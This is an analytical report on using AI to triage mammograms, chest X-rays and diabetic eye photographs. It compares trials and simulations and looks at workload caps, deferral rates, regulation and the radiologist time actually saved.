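Accounts of the trial disagree about whether the AI strategy was non-inferior. Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, reports that its recall rate was, but the abstract of the journal article calls the recall rate "not noninferior". The abstract is the better source, and its figures fit that verdict:

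| Outcome | Double reading | AI strategy | Change (plausible range) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.3 | 7.3 | +15.2% (6.6% to 24.4%) | Better than double reading |
| Women recalled | 4.8% | 5.5% | +14.8% (9.0% to 20.6%) | Did not meet the non-inferiority standard |

The AI strategy found about 31 more cancers and recalled about 220 more women, or about seven extra recalls for each extra cancer. That ratio is much the same as in standard screening, and many programmes might accept it. But the increase of seven recalls per 1,000 women is well above EDITH's limit of two, and every recall takes up clinic time.

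Recalls rose even though radiologists read far fewer mammograms. The AI did not recall anyone itself, so the increase came from the examinations that radiologists still read. The AI's support and the higher rate of disease in those examinations could both have made radiologists more willing to recall, but we cannot tell from the trial how much each contributed.

The increase was also limited to ordinary mammograms. ScreenPoint Medical, which makes the AI, reports in *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* that the trial included 17,333 mammograms and 13,968 tomosynthesis examinations. Among women with mammograms, detection rose by 1.6 per 1,000 and recalls by 1.3 percentage points. With tomosynthesis, both stayed about the same and the workload fell by 65.5%. Tomosynthesis may therefore be the better place to start leaving examinations unread by humans, although comparing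 the two was not the trial's main purpose.

Because both strategies covered every woman, radiologists still read the low-risk examinations as part of standard screening. This made the trial safe and showed which cancers the AI strategy would have missed, but it also means that nobody in the trial relied on the AI's clearance alone. The published results do not yet include interval cancers, so AITIC provides weaker evidence on missed cancers than MASAI, although its AI strategy removed far more readings.

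A Norwegian study suggests that AI could remove slightly more readings, but it used only old examinations. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes the study, in which an AI scored 30,724 tomosynthesis examinations from the national programme. The AI's AUC was 0.93 for cancers found at screening and interval cancers together, and adding the women's earlier images made no significant difference. The Norwegian researchers suggest letting the AI read first and sending only high-risk examinations to a radiologist. This could reduce human reading by about 70% but would miss 2.7% of the cancers found at screening.

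A cut of that size is possible only if no radiologist reads some of the examinations. Radiologists would see about 30% of all women's images if two read each remaining examination, or about 60% if one did. The 2.7% probably represents only five to seven women, assuming 6 to 9 cancers per 1,000, so the true rate is quite uncertain. But the AI might have flagged some interval cancers that both radiologists missed, which the 2.7% does not account for.

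### A fixed threshold or a fixed workload

All of these programmes fix a score threshold and let the workload follow. A cap works the other way round. If S is the AI's score and t is the threshold,

share with more human reading = P(S > t)

A programme can choose t and accept the resulting share, or it can choose a target share, β, and adjust t until the share equals β. AuntMinnie's *AI software can cut screening mammography workload* describes a simulation of the second approach, in which researchers left the mammograms with the lowest 60%, 70% or 80% of scores unread and counted the missed cancers.

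The difference is easy to overlook because developers often use a workload target to set the threshold. Vara chose the PRAIM threshold so that the AI would tag 60% of mammograms as normal in older German data. In use, it tagged 56.7%. If only the untagged mammograms had gone to radiologists, they would have read 43.3% of the total instead of 40%, or 8% more than planned. Leibig and colleagues saw a drift in the other direction, with the same thresholds correctly clearing 60.7% of mammograms at the sites that had supplied the training data and 63.0% at the two new ones.

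A new scanner can cause a much larger shift. Suppose a programme has been reading 40% of its mammograms and replaces half of its scanners. On images from the new ones, the AI's scores are higher by half a standard deviation, although the women are no different. If the scores follow a bell curve, the shares of mammograms that go to radiologists are:

| | Old scanners | New scanners | All women |
|---|---|---|---|
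| Before the change | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| After it, with a fixed threshold | 40% | 60% | 50% |
| After it, with a fixed workload | 30% | 50% | 40% |

With a fixed threshold, the new scanners' inflated scores give radiologists a quarter more to read. A fixed workload prevents that increase, but the AI then clears more women scanned on the old machines, because the inflated scores of other women push them down the ranking. If the new scanners lowered scores instead, a fixed threshold would let the AI clear more women, and the first sign would be a welcome drop in workload. Setting a separate threshold for each type of scanner fixes the problem under either rule. EDITH includes a study of how accurate each AI system is with each manufacturer's scanners.

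A software update can change what a score means. Vara updated its AI models three times during PRAIM. After an update, a threshold of 0.2 might clear half of the women or three quarters, so a programme with a fixed threshold has to recalibrate before switching to the new version. It can estimate the new workload by running the update on a few thousand recent mammograms, but checking the share of missed cancers still takes hundreds of confirmed cases. If a programme fixes the workload instead, the threshold adjusts automatically within days, since setting it requires only recent scores.

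If the new version is better at ranking women by risk, the benefit also depends on which of the two rules a programme follows. Suppose the old version had to pass 40% of mammograms to human readers to include 97% of cancers, and the new one needs to pass only 30%. A programme that recalibrates its threshold to stay at 97% saves a quarter of its reading, while one that keeps passing on 40% saves no reading but misses fewer cancers.

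But a fixed workload can hide a serious fault. If a botched update made the scores random, radiologists would still receive exactly 40% of the mammograms, so nothing would look unusual, but they would see only 40% of the cancers. With a fixed threshold, the share of mammograms above it would probably rise or fall sharply, and someone would notice.

A change in the population matters mainly if it changes healthy women's scores. If the number of women with cancer rises from 6 to 9 per 1,000, at most 3 more mammograms per 1,000 exceed a fixed threshold, an increase radiologists would hardly notice. An influx of women attending for the first time could have a greater effect. In PRAIM, radiologists without AI recalled 96.5 per 1,000 of these women, compared with 25.7 per 1,000 of those who had attended before. First-time attenders have no earlier mammograms for comparison, and the AI may also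 give their mammograms higher scores.

Suppose 60% of first-time attenders and 35% of other women score above the threshold. If first-time attenders go from 20% of those screened to 40%, perhaps because the programme starts inviting younger women, the share above the threshold rises from 40% to 45%. With a fixed threshold, radiologists read 500 more mammograms for every 10,000 women. If their workload is fixed instead, only the AI reads the mammograms of 500 women who would previously have had theirs read by radiologists.

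Neither rule helps if the AI becomes worse at telling cancers from healthy tissue. DenseBreast-info's *Reduced AI Performance in Dense Breasts* (2026) describes a study of 200,000 Norwegian mammograms in which a widely used AI performed worse on dense breasts, where white tissue can hide a tumour. A programme with more women with dense breasts might therefore miss more cancers under either rule. In PRAIM, detection increased about as much for dense breasts (18.7%) as for others (16.6%), but two radiologists read all of those mammograms, so the results do not remove this concern.

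A programme can get some of the advantages of both rules by fixing the threshold and monitoring the workload. For a centre that screens 2,000 women a month and passes 40% of their cases to readers, the standard error of the monthly share is 1.1 percentage points, so the centre would usually detect a shift as large as PRAIM's within a month or two. If the share rises above what readers can manage, screening mammograms can wait a few days while the centre finds the cause.

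The comparison below counts all human readings, in order of the size of the cut.

| Study | Design | Triage rule | Read by at least one person | Cut in readings | Cancers found | Recalls | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRAIM, Germany | Observational, 461,818 women | Two readers for all, with AI advice | 100% | None (56.7% if nobody read normal-tagged mammograms) | 6.7 per 1,000, against 5.7 | 3.7%, against 3.8% | Radiologists chose when to use AI |
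| Leibig and colleagues, Germany | Simulation on old mammograms | AI decides confident cases for one of two readers | 100% | About 32% | Sensitivity 89.8%, against 87.2% for one radiologist | Specificity 94.3%, against 93.4% | No interval cancers |
| French study | Simulation on 55,589 old mammograms | No second reading if low risk | 100% | About 38% | Probably loses 1 of 12 found by second readers | Not tested in use | Very few cancers |
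| MASAI, Sweden | Randomised, 105,934 women | One reader for scores 1–9, two for 10 | 100% | 44% | 29% more; interval cancers 1.55 per 1,000, against 1.76 | 2.2%, against 2.0% (earlier results) | Little variety in sites and scanners |
| EDITH, England | Randomised, about 660,000 women planned | AI as second reader, or one or two readers by score | 100% | At most 50% | No results yet | No results yet | Full results after 2031 |
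| AITIC, Spain | Paired trial, 31,301 women | No reader if low risk, two otherwise | About 36% | 63.6% | 7.3 per 1,000, against 6.3 | 5.5%, against 4.8% | No interval cancers yet |
| Norwegian study | Simulation on 30,724 old examinations | No reader if low risk | 30% to 60% | About 70% | Misses 2.7% of those found at screening | Not tested in use | Few missed cancers to count |

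## Chest X-rays and eye screening: how many cases still need a human

Hospital chest X-rays are harder for an AI to clear than screening mammograms. Fewer than 1% of screening mammograms show cancer, while about half of hospital chest X-rays may show something abnormal, and radiologists have to check them for dozens of problems. Eye photographs from people with diabetes are closer to mammograms in this respect, but some are too blurred or dark to grade.

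Suppose an AI clears the images it considers normal and defers everything else, including images it can't grade. The deferral rate is then

q + (1 − q) · [p · sensitivity + (1 − p) · (1 − specificity)]

where q is the share of images that the AI can't grade and p is the share of the rest that are abnormal. Even a perfect AI would defer q + (1 − q) · p. A hospital can't set the cap below that level unless it also lets the AI report abnormal images.

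### Clearing normal chest X-rays

In *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs*, Storey, Chung and colleagues (2026) ran a commercial AI on 63,083 chest X-rays at five NHS hospital sites over 12 months. The trial was silent, meaning the AI's output did not affect patients' care. The AI classified 20% of the X-rays as normal, so a human would still have had to read 80%. Its sensitivity was 97% and its specificity 35%. Together, these figures imply that about 47% of the X-rays were abnormal.

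Experts found 31 clinically significant misses among the 12,422 X-rays that the AI cleared, a rate of 0.25%, or one in 400. The paper gives the rate as 0.05% of all X-rays, but the AI can only miss something on an X-ray that it clears. The experts reviewed only cases where the AI and the radiologist's report disagreed, so they could not find abnormalities that both had missed.

*Real-World Performance of Autonomously Reporting Normal Chest Radiographs in NHS Trusts* (2023) describes an AI that also cleared 20% of X-rays, in this case ones that GPs had requested. It wrongly cleared 36, which is 0.77% of all the X-rays and about 4% of those it cleared. Radiologists who audited the errors considered none of them clinically significant. The AI cleared only about 940 X-rays, so this result is compatible with the earlier one in 400.

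The share of X-rays that an AI can clear depends heavily on who is being X-rayed. The next table combines Storey and colleagues' results with counts from a 2026 review by Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*.

| Setting | X-rays | Abnormal | Cleared by the AI | Abnormal X-rays wrongly cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visa screening, United Arab Emirates | 1,309,443 | 1.5% | 71.5% | 3.8% |
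| Health screening, South Korea | 5,887 | 11% | 42.9% | 2.8% |
| Five NHS hospital sites | 63,083 | 47% | 20% | 3% |
| General hospital, Singapore | 20,944 | 61% | 28.6% | 2.4% |
| Hospitals in Denmark | 1,529 | 72% | 8.5% | 0.9% |

In the visa centres, where few people had anything wrong, 95% of the X-rays that the AI flagged were normal. In the Danish hospitals, most of the flagged X-rays were abnormal, so a better AI would still have flagged them.

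The Danish researchers also used a very cautious threshold. HealthITAnalytics' *AI Could Safely Automate Some X-ray Interpretation* puts the share of X-rays the AI could safely report at 7.8%, excluding the few abnormal ones it cleared by mistake. RSNA's *AI Accurately Identifies Normal and Abnormal Chest X-Rays* gives a figure of 11.6% for outpatients, who more often have normal X-rays.

The same group then studied where to set the threshold, using 1,961 X-rays from four hospitals. RSNA's *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-rays* (2024) reports that the AI correctly cleared 24.5% of the unremarkable X-rays at 99.9% sensitivity and 52.7% at 98%. Moving from the strictest threshold to the loosest clears about 206 more unremarkable X-rays and 23 more that have something to report, or one with a finding for every nine without. Many of those 23 would have only minor findings.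 Even at the loosest threshold, the AI had a lower rate of critical misses than the radiologists' original reports.

That comparison makes the AI look slightly better than it is, because its threshold made it much more sensitive than the radiologists, who had missed 12.8% of the remarkable X-rays. When the researchers set the AI to miss the same number, its misses were more serious on average than theirs. The lead researcher, Louis Plesner, suggests that radiologists, unlike the AI, take the patient's situation into account. To match its current standard of care, a hospital therefore needs an AI that misses fewer abnormalities than its radiologists do.

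Vasilev and colleagues are more optimistic. They conclude that AI is ready to clear chest X-rays on its own, and say it can clear a "weighted average" of 42.3% of them. That figure is the unweighted average of the 12 results in their table, so a test on 810 X-rays counts as much as one on 1.3 million. The average also includes an Indian study in which the AI cleared 99.8% of X-rays and missed a third of the abnormal ones.

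The review relies most on a study of 575,549 preventive X-rays in Moscow, which several of the same researchers carried out. The AI cleared 54.8% of the X-rays, including only 290 by mistake, or about one in 1,100 of those it cleared. But the review shows no false alarms among the 260,058 X-rays the AI flagged, which is hard to believe. It would mean that 45% of people having a routine check had an abnormal chest X-ray, whereas the review gives the usual range as 1% to 20%. Perhaps the study counted every flagged X-ray as abnormal.

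The Moscow study is still useful on costs, which fell by 43.7%. The saving was smaller than the share of X-rays cleared, partly because the AI itself costs money. The researchers also propose having two AIs check each X-ray and resolving any doubt in the patient's favour. They expect this to save 40.4%.

### Who may sign the report

The law can require a deferral rate of 100%, however good the AI is. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) explain in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* that UK radiation regulations require a human to sign off each report, so an AI may not report even a normal chest X-ray on its own. Data protection law may also give patients a right to refuse a fully automated diagnosis, in which case hospitals would need some human reading time for those who opt out.

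The European Economic Area allows more. Oxipit's ChestLink has a European certificate for clearing chest X-rays that it classifies as normal with high confidence. The Swedish imaging company Sectra announced in April that it had bought Oxipit (Sectra, 2026).

In the United States, AI for chest X-rays mostly works alongside a radiologist. Users of qXR-Detect, for example, may not treat its output as the primary interpretation under the device's approved uses (Innolitics' database of device clearances). In April 2026 the FDA refused to exempt some radiology AI from review before sale, partly because of concerns about false results and uneven performance (Becker's Hospital Review, *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*). Two newer devices that draft whole chest X-ray reports have received the FDA's breakthrough designation (Palmer, 2026, *FDA gives generative AI in radiology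 two breakthrough designation nods*). That status speeds up review but does not authorise sale, and a radiologist would still check each draft.

Radiologists are divided on whether AI is ready to read chest X-rays alone. In an informal poll around a debate at RSNA's 2025 meeting, 68% of respondents agreed that it was not.

Even where the law permits it, someone has to decide what "normal" means. Nash and colleagues point out that studies define it differently. The AI can clear many more X-rays if old rib fractures and the usual age-related changes count as normal. Some patients also need more tests even when their X-ray is normal. For example, a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss may need a CT scan, and a radiologist who reads the request can say so.

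Nash and colleagues suggest that radiologists read a random sample of the X-rays that the AI clears. This is sensible, but it finds serious misses slowly. At Storey and colleagues' rate of one serious miss per 400 cleared X-rays, radiologists reading 5% of those from all five sites would read about 620 a year and find one or two misses.

### Many findings on one X-ray

An AI that looks for many things has many chances to raise a false alarm. If it checks for k findings, and each has a false-alarm rate of f independently of the others, its specificity for the whole X-ray is

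(1 − f)^k

An AI that checks for one finding with a false-alarm rate of 1% wrongly flags 1% of normal X-rays. The AI in the 2024 Danish study scored each X-ray for 85 findings, and the researchers used the highest score. If each finding had a 1% false-alarm rate and the false alarms were independent, the AI would flag 57% of normal X-rays. To flag only 10%, it would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.12% per finding. In practice, false alarms tend to occur together on the same X-rays, so the AI would flag somewhat fewer normal X-rays than if they were independent.

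The number of findings also changes what a deferral rate means. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) tested deferral on Collab-CXR, a set of 324 chest X-rays that radiologists had read both with and without AI help. For each of 14 findings on each X-ray, the system chose between the AI's answer, a radiologist's answer and the answer of a radiologist who had seen the AI's. The third option, which is new, lets the system show the AI's opinion only where this seems to help.

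| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | 91.9% |
| AI alone | 92.0% |
| Radiologist with AI guidance | 92.3% |
| Ordinary deferral | 92.0% |
| Deferral with optional guidance | 97.5% |

The last system deferred 38.2% of decisions. That rate resulted from optimizing the system for accuracy and was not a preset limit, so it doesn't show how well the system would perform under a cap of, say, 20%.

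It also doesn't mean that radiologists could skip 62% of the X-rays. A radiologist has to open an X-ray if the system defers even one of its 14 findings. If deferrals were random, 99.9% of X-rays would have at least one. A version of the system that used only the type of finding, without the image or the AI's answer, was just as accurate. That version makes the same choice about a given finding on every X-ray, so if it defers any finding, a radiologist has to open every X-ray.

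The jump in accuracy is also surprisingly large, given that guidance alone raised radiologists' accuracy by only 0.4 points. Sun and colleagues suspect that ordinary deferral failed because it learned accidental patterns in a small dataset. They also had to combine the answers of up to ten radiologists into one imaginary reader, who may be more accurate than the radiologist on duty. On two larger datasets, deferral with guidance reached 98.8% and 96.9%, compared with 95.0% and 95.3% for ordinary deferral, but the guided answers in those tests were simulated.

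A different approach keeps the radiologist on every X-ray but tries to reduce the attention each one needs. Sanchez, Alford and colleagues (2023), in *AI-clinician collaboration via disagreement prediction*, studied records of 9,775 patients at a Vietnamese hospital that used an AI called DrAid. According to the paper, the AI and the radiologist disagreed on 6.5% of findings on average, though the rates it lists for each finding average 5.3%. Because disagreement is rare, a second model that predicts where it will occur could let the radiologist skim the other findings.

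The proposed design puts findings with a predicted disagreement at the top of the screen and requires the radiologist to answer yes or no to the serious ones. Where the model predicts agreement, findings the AI detected go directly into the report, and the others are hidden unless the radiologist searches for them. Sanchez and colleagues estimated that this design would reduce the radiologist's work by only 4.8% compared with a plain list of the AI's findings.

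This is because agreements greatly outnumber disagreements. Suppose the AI gives 1,000 answers and the radiologist would disagree with 60. A model that catches 80% of those disagreements flags 48 of them. The last column gives Sanchez and colleagues' estimates.

| False-alarm rate | Disagreements flagged | Agreements flagged by mistake | Change in workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 48 | 9 | −9.6% |
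| 3% | 48 | 28 | −4.8% |
| 10% | 48 | 94 | +12.0% |

Each false alarm takes up a lot of the radiologist's attention. In the simulation, a finding that stays out of sight takes one unit of attention, while a serious finding at the top of the screen takes four, plus one for the answer. Each extra percentage point of false alarms adds about 2.4% to the workload, so the saving disappears at a false-alarm rate of about 5%. Catching more of the disagreements made much less difference.

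Those costs were reasonable guesses, and the researchers simulated the second model's predictions with weighted coin flips instead of building it. One radiologist read more than 99% of the X-rays after seeing the AI's suggestions, so some of the agreement may be due to automation bias.

Real data also show many false alarms. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs*, software compared an AI's findings with radiologists' finished reports on 25,104 X-rays and flagged 21.1% of them as inconsistent. Two rounds of human checking found a clinically relevant miss in 35 of the flagged X-rays, or one for every 151 flags. An outside radiologist did the first round, which moved that work away from the hospital's own staff but did not eliminate it.

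### Eye screening

People with diabetes need regular photographs of the back of the eye, because retinopathy can damage sight before they notice anything. A screening programme can let an AI decide who goes to an eye clinic, or have human graders check the AI's positive results first. This check takes more grading but sends fewer healthy people to the clinic.

Goatman, Charnley and colleagues (2011), in *Assessment of Automated Disease Detection in Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Using Two-Field Photography*, found that 4.2% of 8,271 screening visits in South London produced photographs that nobody could assess. Suppose a programme has the same rate and screens 10,000 people. Of those with usable photographs, 5% need referral, and the AI has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 90%. (These last three figures are invented.) If the human graders make no mistakes, the results are:

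| | AI alone | AI, then human graders |
|---|---|---|
| People whose photographs a human grades | 0 | 1,365 |
| Correct referrals | 455 | 455 |
| Unnecessary referrals | 910 | 0 |
| People who need new photographs or an examination | 420 | 420 |

Human grading avoids 910 clinic visits but requires 1,365 gradings, so it saves money if a visit costs more than one and a half times as much as a grading, as a specialist appointment almost certainly does. Full automation makes more sense where no trained graders are available, or where the AI's specificity is so high that graders would have few false positives to correct.

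Scotland's eye screening programme long ago adopted the mixed arrangement, in which software replaces the first human grader and a person looks only at images with suspected retinopathy. *Artificial Intelligence and Corneal Confocal Microscopy* reports that this cut manual grading by more than 35% and was cost-effective. *Action on diabetic macular oedema* reports early evidence that automated grading was accurate enough to be a cost-effective alternative to human grading alone.

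The reduction can be much larger where few people have the disease. *Screening Referable Diabetic Retinopathy Using a Semi-automated Deep Learning Algorithm Assisted Approach* used 88,363 photographs from the Lingtou Eye Cohort Study, taken between 2011 and 2017. People re-graded 8,975 of them, about 10%. Only 1.4% were positive, but graders also looked at other photographs of the same participants. They did not re-grade participants whose photographs were all negative, so the study provides little evidence about disease that the AI missed completely.

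On average, 4.7% of those photographs were ungradable. Participants had about four photographs each, so if ungradable ones occurred at random, nearly 18% of people would have at least one. The actual share should be lower, since a cataract or a small pupil can spoil all of a person's photographs. But a programme that plans its staffing from the rate per photograph could still end up well short of reviewers.

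Small studies don't settle the question of cost. *A pilot cost-analysis study comparing AI-based EyeArt® and ophthalmologist assessment* found that an AI and an ophthalmologist in Oslo agreed almost perfectly, but it included only 33 women, two of whom had an ungradable image. The AI's sensitivity was 100%, but could plausibly be as low as 73.5%.

### How low the cap can go

The formula at the start of this section gives the lowest deferral rate a perfect AI could reach in each setting. The last column shows the share of cases that the AIs in the studies deferred, or would defer in the eye-screening example.

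| Setting | Perfect AI | Actual or example AI |
|---|---|---|
| Visa screening X-rays | 1.5% | 28.5% |
| Eye screening (example) | 9% | 18% |
| Health screening X-rays, South Korea | 11% | 57% |
| NHS hospital X-rays | 47% | 80% |

The gap between the columns comes mostly from false alarms, so a better AI or a shorter list of findings can narrow it. But with a shorter list, the AI will clear X-rays that show findings left off the list. In eye screening, nearly half of the 9% comes from poor photographs, and staff can reduce that share by retaking them while the patient is still in the room.

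Prevalence is harder to change, but a hospital can choose which patients to include. Starting with X-rays that GPs request would usually allow a lower cap than including patients on the wards, who are more likely to have something wrong.

The radiologist in an earlier example had time for only 36 of 600 X-rays a day, a cap of 6%. If 47% of those X-rays are abnormal, as in the NHS trial, 282 a day are abnormal, and the AI alone would report at least 246 of those. A certificate to clear normal X-rays does not cover reporting abnormal ones, so the hospital would need either an AI approved to diagnose disease by itself or enough radiologists to read at least 282 X-rays a day. With the AI in the trial, radiologists would have to read about 480 a day.

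## Whether fewer readings save reviewers' time

Most studies so far count the cases or readings that AI removes. This count is a poor measure of time saved, because some cases take much longer to read than others and reading images is only part of a radiologist's job. Changing who reads the images can also create work later, when more patients come back for tests.

### Breast screening in Norway

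In *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026) calculated how much radiologist time Norway's screening programme would save if AI replaced one of the two radiologists who read each mammogram. They regard this as the largest cut that European guidelines and the AI Act currently allow. In 2024 the programme carried out 247,122 examinations at 16 breast centres, which had 70.7 full-time radiologist positions in total.

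The median reading took 25 seconds and the mean was 41 seconds. (The researchers left out readings of more than ten minutes, assuming that something had interrupted the radiologist.) The mean matters more for workload, because a few long readings use up a lot of time. To avoid underestimating the work, the researchers allowed a full minute per reading. Two readings of every examination then take

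247,122 × 2 minutes ≈ 8,237 hours

or 6.5 person-years, at 180 working days of seven hours. Replacing one reader cuts this to 3.3 person-years. But these radiologists also examine women with symptoms, so screen-reading only falls from 9% of their total work to about 4.5%.

With the measured mean of 41 seconds, the saving is even smaller, at 2.2 person-years or about 3% of their work. *An economic scenario analysis of implementing artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* (2025) similarly found that AI cut the number of readings by 30–50% but saved only 3–4% of the radiologist time available at the centres.

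Replacing one reader would save more time at some centres than at others. Screen-reading took 5% of radiologists' time at the least affected centres and 21% at the most affected one, which had two positions and almost 16,000 examinations. Replacing one reader there would free about a tenth of the radiologists' time. The true shares may be somewhat higher at every centre, because the calculation includes vacant positions.

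### The work that follows a reading

In Norway, 7.2% of examinations go to consensus. Hovda and colleagues allowed five minutes for each discussion, with an average of 2.5 radiologists taking part. The programme recalls 3.2% of women, and each recall takes one radiologist about an hour.

| Task | Share of examinations | Radiologist time per case | Average over all examinations | Person-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
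| Two readings | 100% | 2 min | 2.0 min | 6.5 |
| Consensus | 7.2% | 12.5 min | 0.9 min | 2.9 |
| Recall | 3.2% | 60 min | 1.9 min | 6.3 |

Recalls therefore take almost as much time as all the readings put together. Replacing one reader saves one minute per examination, so the saving disappears at the recall rate R for which

60 × (R − 0.032) = 1

This gives a break-even recall rate of about 4.9%. In one of Hovda and colleagues' scenarios, the recall rate rises to 5.5%, which adds 4.5 person-years of recall work. Reading takes 3.3 fewer person-years, so the radiologists' total work increases by 1.2 person-years.

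The break-even rate is 4.9% if consensus work stays constant, a recall takes an hour, and the remaining reader works at the same speed as before. It falls to 4.3% if a reading takes 41 seconds instead of a minute, or if readings still take a minute but the share of examinations that go to consensus rises to 10%.

Recalls have risen by less than this in the trials. Based on the Norwegian times, the rise of 0.2 percentage points in MASAI's earlier results would add about 7 seconds per woman screened, and AITIC's rise of 0.7 points would add about 25 seconds. Such increases reduce the time saved but don't eliminate it.

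A programme could also save time by recalling fewer women. If AI helped radiologists cut the consensus rate to 5% and the recall rate to 2%, Norway would save 3.3 person-years while keeping both readers, as much as it would save by replacing one of them. It would be difficult to do this without missing cancers.

A randomised trial in Norway is testing a mixture of these effects. It plans to include 150,000 women, according to BiotechHunter's *Artificial Intelligence in Mammography Screening in Norway*. One radiologist reads examinations that the AI scores from 1 to 7, and two read the rest. Scores above 9.8 go to consensus automatically. If each reading takes a minute and 70% of examinations score 7 or below, single reading saves about 42 seconds per woman on average. Each extra 1% of women sent to consensus by the automatic rule reduces this saving by about 8 seconds.

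### Quick cases and slow ones

The 42-second figure is probably too high, because low-scoring examinations tend to be quick to read. Suppose a radiologist has 100 cases, of which 90 take 30 seconds each and 10 take five minutes each. The quick cases take 45 minutes and the slow ones 50, for a total of 95. If an AI removes 60 of the quick cases, the number of cases falls by 60%, but the reading time falls by only 30 minutes, or 32%.

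In general,

share of time saved = share of cases removed × (their mean time ÷ mean time of all cases)

Here the mean over all 100 cases is 57 seconds, so the saving is 0.6 × 30/57, or 32%. Reading times in PRAIM followed a weaker form of this pattern.

The 40 remaining cases average 98 seconds each, so a department that plans staffing with the old average will set aside too little time.

### Are radiologists faster with AI?

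AI could also save time by making each reading faster. Wenderott, Krups and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of artificial intelligence implementation on efficiency in medical imaging*, reviewed 48 studies of AI in everyday clinical use. Of the 33 that measured time, 22 found that tasks took less time with AI, and 13 of those reductions were statistically significant. Eight found no reduction. In the other three, readers consulted the AI only after a normal reading, so the task necessarily took longer.

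The evidence behind the two-thirds figure is weak. More than half of the 48 studies had actual or potential conflicts of interest, and 17 of the studies that reported times did not explain how they obtained them. When Wenderott and colleagues pooled similar studies, they found no significant effect on the time to read CT scans, carry out colonoscopies or report suspected brain haemorrhages. The results varied so much that the pooled estimate for CT reading was compatible with either a large saving or a substantial slowdown. *Facilitators and Barriers to Implementing AI in Routine Medical Imaging*, which may cover many of the same studies, reports efficiency gains in 22 of 31 studies and losses in two.

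Some radiologists get slower with AI. In *Concordance rate of radiologists and a commercialized deep-learning solution for chest X-ray*, a study of health screening, the median reading time rose from 14 seconds to 19 after the clinics introduced AI. Five extra seconds per image would add 50 minutes a day at a hospital with 600 X-rays a day. *Improving Early Prostate Cancer Detection Through Artificial Intelligence* describes one study in which reporting time fell from 170 seconds to 66 and another in which it rose from about 4.0 minutes to 4.7.

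*Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography*, a study from Singapore, found that AI saved radiologists 8 to 20 seconds per mammogram, depending on their experience. But consultants there averaged 81 seconds without AI, about twice the Norwegian mean, so Norwegian readers have less time to save. In *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound*, the median time over all readings fell from 6 seconds to 3, but only one of the six readers saved more than a second.

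How much radiologists have to report can affect their reading time more than AI does. *Evaluation of the performance of radiologists assisted by AI* timed six radiologists looking for cancer that had spread to the liver. When they had to report every lesion, AI cut the median time from 38 seconds to 30. When they had to report only suspicious lesions, they took 18 seconds without AI and 17 with it.

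Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found evidence that the 227 radiologists in their experiment became faster as they got used to the software. A study that always tests reading with AI after reading without it would also count some of this improvement from practice as time saved by AI.

Forecasts of large time savings depend mostly on the assumption that no human will read some cases. *The Effect of AI on the Radiologist Workforce* predicts that AI will reduce radiologists' working time by 33%, with a range of 14% to 49%. Its main estimate assumes that half of mammograms and 40% of X-rays will need no human reader. For AI that only points out abnormalities, it assumes a 5% saving in reading time for X-rays and none for other images.

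### False alarms, validation and monitoring

Radiologists have to spend time ruling out an AI's false alarms. *Deep Learning to Detect Intracranial Hemorrhage in a National Teleradiology Program* (2024) studied an AI that flagged possible bleeding on head CT scans at a large remote-reading practice. Only 21% of its flags were correct.

Scans that the AI flagged by mistake took an average of 9 minutes 40 seconds to read, compared with 8 minutes 38 seconds for scans without bleeding that it did not flag. Over 14 months and 4,464 false alarms, the difference adds up to about 77 hours. Some of these scans may have been slow to read anyway, since whatever caused the false alarm could also have slowed a radiologist.

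Before the practice introduced the AI, unremarkable scans took 8 minutes 25 seconds. Afterwards, even unflagged scans took 13 seconds longer, which adds up to another 189 hours over about 52,000 scans. Other changes at the practice could explain that increase, but if the AI caused it, the increase took up more reviewer time than the false alarms did.

Hospitals also have to check that an AI works on their own patients and scanners. In *Radiology Staff Experiences With Integrating Artificial Intelligence Into Radiology Practice*, a study of a Swedish hospital, a radiologist described reviewing 100 to 1,000 cases before the system went live. At an assumed five minutes each, 1,000 cases would take 83 hours. Replacing one reader would save the average Norwegian centre about 257 hours a year but the smallest only 94, so reviewing 1,000 cases could use up most of the smallest centre's first-year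 saving.

Monitoring the AI still takes reviewers' time once it is in use. In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) tested a largely automatic monitoring system at two NHS trusts. Four readers at each trust still had to review 18 X-rays apiece in each of ten sessions over three months, to check whether staff were starting to accept the AI's answers too readily. That is 720 reviews per trust, or 12 hours if each takes a minute. The reviews had some value, because they showed that agreement with the AI rose over time at one trust, a possible sign of growing automation bias.

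Many hospitals monitor their AI by hand or not at all. Chow, Lee and Wu (2025), in *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, interviewed 16 radiologists in Europe and the United States. Ten were not yet monitoring their AI, mostly because their projects were still at an early stage. The most common method was to compare the AI's results with old reports one by one. One radiologist did this work unpaid. Another pointed out that asking colleagues to click a button after every case defeats the purpose of a tool meant to reduce their burden.

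Other staff also do much of the work. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes daily, weekly and yearly checks on 17 imaging algorithms at the Mayo Clinic in the United States. The weekly checks showed that two had stopped receiving images. When another algorithm, which outlines blood vessels in the head and neck, failed to produce a result, imaging specialists had to do the outlining themselves from the beginning, and the median turnaround rose from 19 minutes to 44.

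In June 2023, the NHS in England announced £21 million for chest-imaging AI at 66 trusts. *Implementing artificial intelligence in chest diagnostics for lung disease* (Ramsay, Herbert and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 24 were using the tools by November 2024. Procurement, preparation and monitoring took staff time, so a hospital may lose hours for a year or more before it saves any.

### If the benefit is finding more cancers

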